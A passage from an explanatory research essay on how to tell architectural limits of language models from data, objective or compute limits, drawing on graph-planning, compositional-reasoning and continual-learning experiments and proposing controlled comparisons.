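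Companies have reasons besides technical difficulty not to do the same with general chatbots. Transformer points out that if a model updated itself after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. It also quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who says that a model that keeps learning after release might no longer be the model that passed its safety tests. The fact that most deployed models have frozen weights is therefore weak evidence about whether their architecture would allow them to keep learning.

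### A forecast for 2026

Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026, but there was no agreed test for what would count as a solution. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, set a demanding standard in *Transformer*. He said that to learn at a human level, a system would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting old memories.

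No published system meets that standard, and the tests published during the year don't suggest that any meets a weaker one. The best agent in Continual Learning Bench achieved a quarter of the available improvement. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a large benchmark of realistic office work with documents and software, found that continual learning was still a key challenge for current agents. So on the public evidence, the forecast hadn't come true by the autumn. However, the Continual Learning Bench results predate GPT-6 Astra, which might do considerably better given how well it learns unfamiliar games. Companies may also have unpublished methods.

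Others quoted in *Transformer* expected slower progress or thought the question less important. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the solution was "three or four or five" major papers away. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that models could transform society even if they never learned continually.

Asawa suspects that the field is committing a sunk-cost fallacy by trying to add continual learning to models not designed for it. He would design the architecture, data and learning algorithm together, train the model in a single phase, and let its weights keep changing during deployment. This is close to Javed's position. But the first round of Continual Learning Bench tested no system that updates its weights, so its results can't show whether such a system would learn more than an agent that just keeps its history in context.

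## What evidence would separate an architectural limit from a data or compute limit?

When a system stops improving much as it grows, people often conclude that its architecture has reached a limit. A flattening curve isn't enough to show this. Suppose two kinds of agent have these error rates:

- Agent A: 0.20 + 0.50·N^(−0.3)
- Agent B: 0.70·N^(−0.17)

where N is the size of the model, in multiples of the smallest one tested.

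| N | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Agent A will always fail at least a fifth of its tasks, while B can get as close to perfect as its resources allow. But up to N = 100, their error rates never differ by more than 0.025. If a researcher tests each agent on 1,000 tasks, chance typically shifts a measured error rate by about 0.015, so she could easily mistake one agent for the other. She would also have to estimate the constants from the same noisy results, which makes the two formulas even harder to tell apart.

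Even if a researcher knew there was a floor, she wouldn't know its cause. Training may reward the wrong thing, the data may lack needed information, or the task may be partly unpredictable, like a coin flip. A flat stretch may also be temporary. The puzzle-solving model that Sun and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning had almost no complete successes for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose sharply.

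### Changing one thing at a time

A better approach is to change one part of the system and see whether the failure goes away.

| What the researcher changes | If the system now succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, by writing them by hand | The architecture can compute the answer, and training had failed to find it | This says little, unless someone proves that no weights work, as with XOR and the single-layer perceptron |
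| The objective | The old objective was at least part of the cause | The cause may lie elsewhere, or the new objective may be no better |
| The architecture | The old architecture was at least part of the cause, given this objective | The cause is probably something the two architectures share, or something outside both |
| The data | The old data lacked something the system needed | These data weren't what was missing |
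| The compute, by giving the failing system as much as the successful one | The gap was a compute limit | Compute doesn't explain the gap at this scale |

A single set of weights that can do a task proves that the architecture can do it, but even a hundred failed training runs don't prove that no such weights exist. A comparison between architectures also has to keep everything else the same, because a new design with more weights or longer training may win for that reason. Most comparisons of continual-learning designs had this problem.

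Sometimes a failure comes from the combination of objective and architecture. Suppose a transformer fails with one objective but succeeds with another, while a different network succeeds with both. Changing either the objective or the architecture would fix the failure, so neither is the sole cause.

### Finding a path through a graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a planning task that is easy for a person. The model reads a list of arrows between numbered points, in random order. The arrows form several separate chains, or arms, that lead away from one starting point, and the model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. For example, it might read:

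8→3, 5→6, 1→8, 2→9, 5→1, 6→2; start 5, goal 9

The arms are 5→1→8→3 and 5→6→2→9, so the answer is 5, 6, 2, 9. Only the first step is difficult, because two arrows leave 5. The simplest way to choose is to work backwards from 9, since 2 leads to 9, 6 leads to 2, and 5 leads to 6.

Standard next-token training gives the model the correct earlier part of the answer each time it predicts a token. To predict the 2, the model has 5 and 6, and only needs to find the one arrow that leaves 6. It can predict the 9 the same way. It therefore gets every token after the first step right without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

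The cheat does harm because it keeps the model from learning the first step. Once the model relies on it, that step's token is the only one it can still learn from, and a partly correct method doesn't help predict that token. Suppose tracing an arm back takes four operations and the network has 10 candidates for each. Only one of the 10,000 combinations gives the right answer, and getting three of the four operations right is no better than getting none. If the model had needed to work out the later points for itself, predicting each one would have helped it learn one of these operations.

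Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and the recurrent model Mamba on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the examples perfectly. On new graphs with d arms, the models were correct about 1/d of the time, no better than picking an arm at random. When the researchers forced the first step onto a random arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whatever the goal was.

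Since the transformer and Mamba both failed, attention probably wasn't the cause. Training on more graphs of the same kind wouldn't remove the cheat, because it works on all of them. When the answer was written backwards, from the goal to the start, every step became a simple lookup, and even the models trained from scratch could solve the task.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also changed the objective by replacing the earlier answer tokens with uninformative placeholders, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. In most cases the models couldn't fit even the training examples. But on some easier graphs a model succeeded, and it learned the later points of the path first, as one would expect if it was working backwards.

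A milder change was more reliable. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, gave a transformer extra output layers that predict tokens further ahead. They used these layers only in training, so the finished model still wrote one token at a time. On graphs with two arms of five points each, accuracy stayed at 50% with ordinary training for every model size and amount of data they tried. Training the model to predict one additional token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples.

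A mathematical analysis of a smaller case suggests why predicting the token after next helps. When each arm has only three points, that token is the goal itself. Learning to predict it trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then find the point that leads there. Ordinary next-token training mixes up the signals for the two layers.

Huang and colleagues also made a version of the task in which the path branches at every point, so the cheat no longer works. On this version, ordinary next-token training improved with more data and larger models, though predicting ahead still did better in most settings. A researcher who had tried only the first version might have concluded from the flat curve that transformers trained to predict the next token can't learn to plan.

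The effect of the training objective varies widely between tasks. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. On Countdown, which asks for a way to combine numbers to reach a target, it raised accuracy only from 60% to 65%. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) tested models on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about moving blocks. With more training data, accuracy rose from 46% to 78% for ordinary training and from 51% to 79% for a basic two-token version, so data mattered far more than the objective there. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several objectives that involve predicting further ahead made models noticeably worse at predicting the next token.

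### Other ways to cure the same failure

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, challenged the idea that the objective alone causes the failure. He proved that a GPT-type transformer, in which each token can use only the tokens before it, can perform the task. He did this by writing a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things that transformer layers can do, so a valid program shows that suitable weights exist. The failure is therefore a learnability limit. His program is complicated because information can only move forward through the list of arrows, which are in random order.

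He also varied the architecture. The GPT-type transformer never learned the task, even with extra training examples that paired the same graph with different goals. An encoder-decoder transformer, which can read the graph in both directions before it starts writing, succeeded in at best 5 of 11 runs, though it was also trained on next tokens. A third type, which lets the graph and the answer influence each other freely, succeeded in nearly every run once it had enough layers. However, its training hid random parts of the answer, which also makes shortcuts harder to use.

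The transformer and Mamba have very different layers, but both pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so comparing them couldn't show whether that shared feature contributed to the failure. The results above suggest that it did. The format of the input also mattered. When Frydenlund kept each arm's arrows together in order and put the question before the graph, the GPT-type transformer learned the task in every run. He concludes that the failure comes from combining next-token training with a network that reads only forwards. That seems right to me if the shuffled input is added as a third factor.

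The choice of training examples can also determine whether a model learns the task. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked only for the first point of the path, which left nothing to copy from, and trained each model on arms of a single length. A small transformer learned the task when the arms had three points after the start but failed when they had four. Frydenlund's arms had four, which may explain why he saw no success when he asked for the first point alone. Adding layers didn't help. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights learned the task with up to five points.

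The large models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight points never did better than guessing, yet models trained on arms of five could solve arms of up to eight without further training. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding easier problems to the training data let small transformers handle at least 15 steps. By comparison, a vast increase in size raised the limit only from three steps to five. Networks can evidently carry out much longer plans than they discover when trained only on hard problems.

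In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) found another way to overcome this failure. They used one huge graph of the same shape and had the models memorise its arrows in their weights. The models also trained on complete paths to some of the endpoints, and were then tested on writing paths to others. A transformer and Mamba both succeeded, even though they trained on next tokens. They had arranged the points internally so that the similarity between two points reflected how far apart they were in the graph. This reduced the need for a long search, because the models could use similarity to the endpoint to choose which way to go.

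A model that practises on one fixed graph has an easier job than one that gets a new graph every time, so this isn't a pure comparison between weights and context. Still, it is evidence that a network can sometimes reason with facts stored in its weights in ways it can't easily learn to apply to facts in its context. That fits the emphasis Byrnes and Javed both place on changing the weights.

### Facts that follow from other facts

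The information available to a model during training affects more than planning. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built simple worlds with a fixed number of states. One world has two actions, left and right, and each undoes the other. If moving left from state 7 leads to state 2, moving right from 2 must lead back to 7. Otherwise the layout is random. The models trained on 95% of the possible moves, and the other 5% could all be deduced from moves in the training data.

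Each training example was a short path consisting of a state, an action, the resulting state, a second action and a final state. In next-state training, the model saw the middle state when it predicted the final one. In compositional training, it predicted the same states, but the researchers hid the middle one from its input, so the model had to infer the middle state and apply the second action to the state it inferred.

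| Training | Weights | States in the world | Training steps | Accuracy on training moves | Accuracy on held-out moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-state | 0.33 million | 1,024 | 150,000 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Next-state | 5.57 million | 1,024 | 150,000 | 100% | 0.4% |
| Next-state | 10.16 million | 8,192 | 150,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Next-state | 10.16 million | 8,192 | 300,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Compositional | 10.16 million | 8,192 | 150,000 | 100% | 97.0% |

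Ten million weights is tiny by current standards, so the scaling results alone wouldn't prove much. The last row is far more convincing, because the same network succeeded with the same paths and no more training. Next-state training lets a model memorise each move separately. Compositional training probably works because the model has to use the result of one action as the starting point for another, so it can't learn each move in isolation.

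Detkov and Thomson found the same pattern in recurrent and state-space networks, which again suggests that the layers weren't the problem. It also appeared in a virtual 3D environment, where the model had to predict what an agent would see after moving. When the model predicted the next view with every earlier view visible, it reached 51% accuracy on held-out moves that depended on the rule that forward then right leads to the same place as right then forward. Hiding the middle view raised accuracy to 93%. An agent that learns from experience only by predicting its next observation may therefore remember its moves without learning the rules that connect them.

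Changing the training text while keeping next-token prediction achieved much of what changing the objective had achieved in the simpler worlds. In a further experiment, Detkov and Thomson took facts about people from Wikidata, an online database, such as who was whose parent or successor. They changed the names and fine-tuned language models to predict the next token in two versions of the text. One version used sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other used "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The first version produced about 1% accuracy on unseen facts, while the second produced 73% on grandparents and 45% on a pair of opposite relations, predecessor and successor.

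Compositional training also has limits. With the shortest training paths, accuracy was 95% for moves that followed directly from known ones, 49% for moves that needed one more round of inference, and 15% for moves that needed two more. Longer training paths raised accuracy on moves that needed one more round from 49% to 95%. No model under either kind of training learned that repeating an action a certain number of times leads back to the start. These results don't show whether the networks share an architectural defect or need a third kind of training.

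When the model is tested also matters. In one experiment, the compositional model had learned all its training moves after 1,200 steps but didn't reach 50% on the held-out moves until step 16,000. Someone who stopped the run when the training loss levelled off would have missed the improvement.

### Ceilings that may not be there

A shortage of data can also make scale look useless. Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026), in *The Art of Not Forgetting*, tested a network that updates its weights by local rules, without sending error signals back through all its layers. It learned 15 kinds of text in sequence, including Shakespeare and source code. When they at first used only 150,000 bytes of training data, increasing the network from 6.4 million to 29.8 million weights made almost no difference, which could easily look like an architectural limit.

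But going by the stated settings, each model was trained on the same text more than 600 times. With 3.8 million bytes of data, the larger network forgot slightly less than the smaller one. Its predictions of earlier texts got worse by 0.140 bits per byte, compared with 0.148 for the smaller network. Adding data reduced forgetting much more than adding weights did, since the smaller network's figure was about 0.24 before the data was increased.

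The shortage also affected the transformer that Atmuri and Bhogarajula used for comparison. With 150,000 bytes of data, it predicted text less well than a table of how often each byte follows another, so they discarded those runs. With more data it learned properly, but it still forgot far more than their own network. This difference may be misleading, because their network predicts text much less accurately than a transformer does and so has less to forget. The benchmark is also small and custom-made, so the study is more useful as an example of a hidden data limit than as evidence for a new architecture.

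An apparent ceiling can also come from testing outdated models. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two older transformer families, OPT and Pythia, on multiple-choice maths questions. As the models grew from 70 million to 30 billion weights, their loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1, but their accuracy stayed at 19–20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Their accuracy on arithmetic, however, rose from 2% to 31%.

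A lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. A loss of 3.1 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 4.5%, and a loss of 2.1 to about 12%. If the loss refers to the four answer letters, even the best models assigned much of their probability to outputs that weren't valid answers, and the improvement may mostly reflect learning the format. In another experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on questions from the same benchmark, apparently from a very small sample. Those scores are hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 20%.

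Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and leaves open whether architecture is the cause. Later models make an architectural cause unlikely. Google tested its sleep framework on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, which is also a transformer trained to predict the next token. Before any sleep training, it scored 73.8% on the AIME competition, though it is much smaller than the largest OPT model in Marín's tests. This shows that the broad design allows much better results, but not which change was responsible, because the Qwen3 model's data and later training were also very different.

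### Tests for learning from experience

The same approach works for an agent meant to learn on the job. Suppose it does 10,000 tasks for a simulated company. Later tasks depend on things it could have learned from earlier ones, and some of the rules change along the way. Researchers measure its gain over a copy that is reset after each task, as in Continual Learning Bench. If the gain stops growing after 2,000 tasks, they could try the following comparisons.

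| Comparison | What critics of current models should predict | What defenders should predict |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen model with its history in context, and the same model with weights that update | Javed and Byrnes: the frozen model stops improving at every size, while the updating one continues | Advocates of scale: larger frozen models improve for longer, and the gap closes |
| An ordinary pretrained model, and one trained from the start to keep learning, both updating | Javed: the ordinary model stalls and the other doesn't | Patel: both keep improving |
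| A pretrained model, and one that starts from random weights, both updating | Sutton: the second eventually overtakes the first | Patel: the pretrained model keeps improving, and its human data do no lasting harm |
| An agent that acts, and the same network trained on recordings of that agent | Sutton: the acting agent learns more, however many recordings the other gets | Those who blame the data: enough recordings of actions and their results close most of the gap |

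Before running any of these, it would be worth checking whether the network can hold what it was supposed to learn. Researchers could train a copy on records of all 10,000 tasks at once, in random order, for as long as necessary. This is a practical substitute for writing weights by hand. If the copy performs well, suitable weights exist, and the difficulty is in learning from events as they happen. Sutton's arguments give no reason to expect the copy to fail. Hahn and Raghavan, who think the architecture must change as tasks accumulate, should predict that a network of fixed size will eventually fail even this test, and that adding neurons will let it pass.

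In the first comparison, the frozen model may run out of context, which is a limit of storage or compute rather than of its ability to learn. Researchers should include a version of the job short enough to fit in context, and should test several model sizes and record when each stops improving, as the Zyphra researchers did for loss of plasticity. If that point comes steadily later as models grow, this suggests a compute limit, but if it doesn't change with size, this suggests another cause.

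Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra needs a similar control. If a frozen model still can't answer the questions after reading the textbooks, that supports his view only if the same model can answer them once its weights are trained on those books. If both versions fail, the model may be too small or there may be too few books.

The third comparison has the same problem as the two curves at the start of this section, because the test may end before one model overtakes the other. Suppose the pretrained model's error after t tasks is 0.30·t^(−0.10), and the other model's is 0.90·t^(−0.20). The second model overtakes the first after about 59,000 tasks. If the pretrained model's exponent is −0.12 instead, this takes about 920,000 tasks. Unless Sutton says in advance roughly when he expects the crossover, he could dismiss a result against him by saying the test ended too soon. The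 researchers would also have to include the compute used in pretraining when they match the two models' compute.

The fourth comparison comes closest to Sutton's main claim. Both networks receive the same observations, actions and rewards, but only one chose the actions. Psychologists call this a yoked control. Researchers could run it twice, once with next-token prediction and once with an objective based on reward. If the objective determines how well both networks learn, the main problem with text predictors is what they are trained to do. If the network that chose the actions learns better under both objectives, then choosing actions matters in itself, and no archive of recorded data can replace it.

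All four comparisons can use the same transformer layers throughout, so none of them can show that the layers cause the limit. To test the layers, researchers would have to change only the architecture and keep the objective, the updating rule, the experience and the compute the same. If the transformer is the limit, it should stop learning at every size and with every reasonable updating rule, while some other design keeps learning. The matched tests of new designs so far have been much too short to check this.
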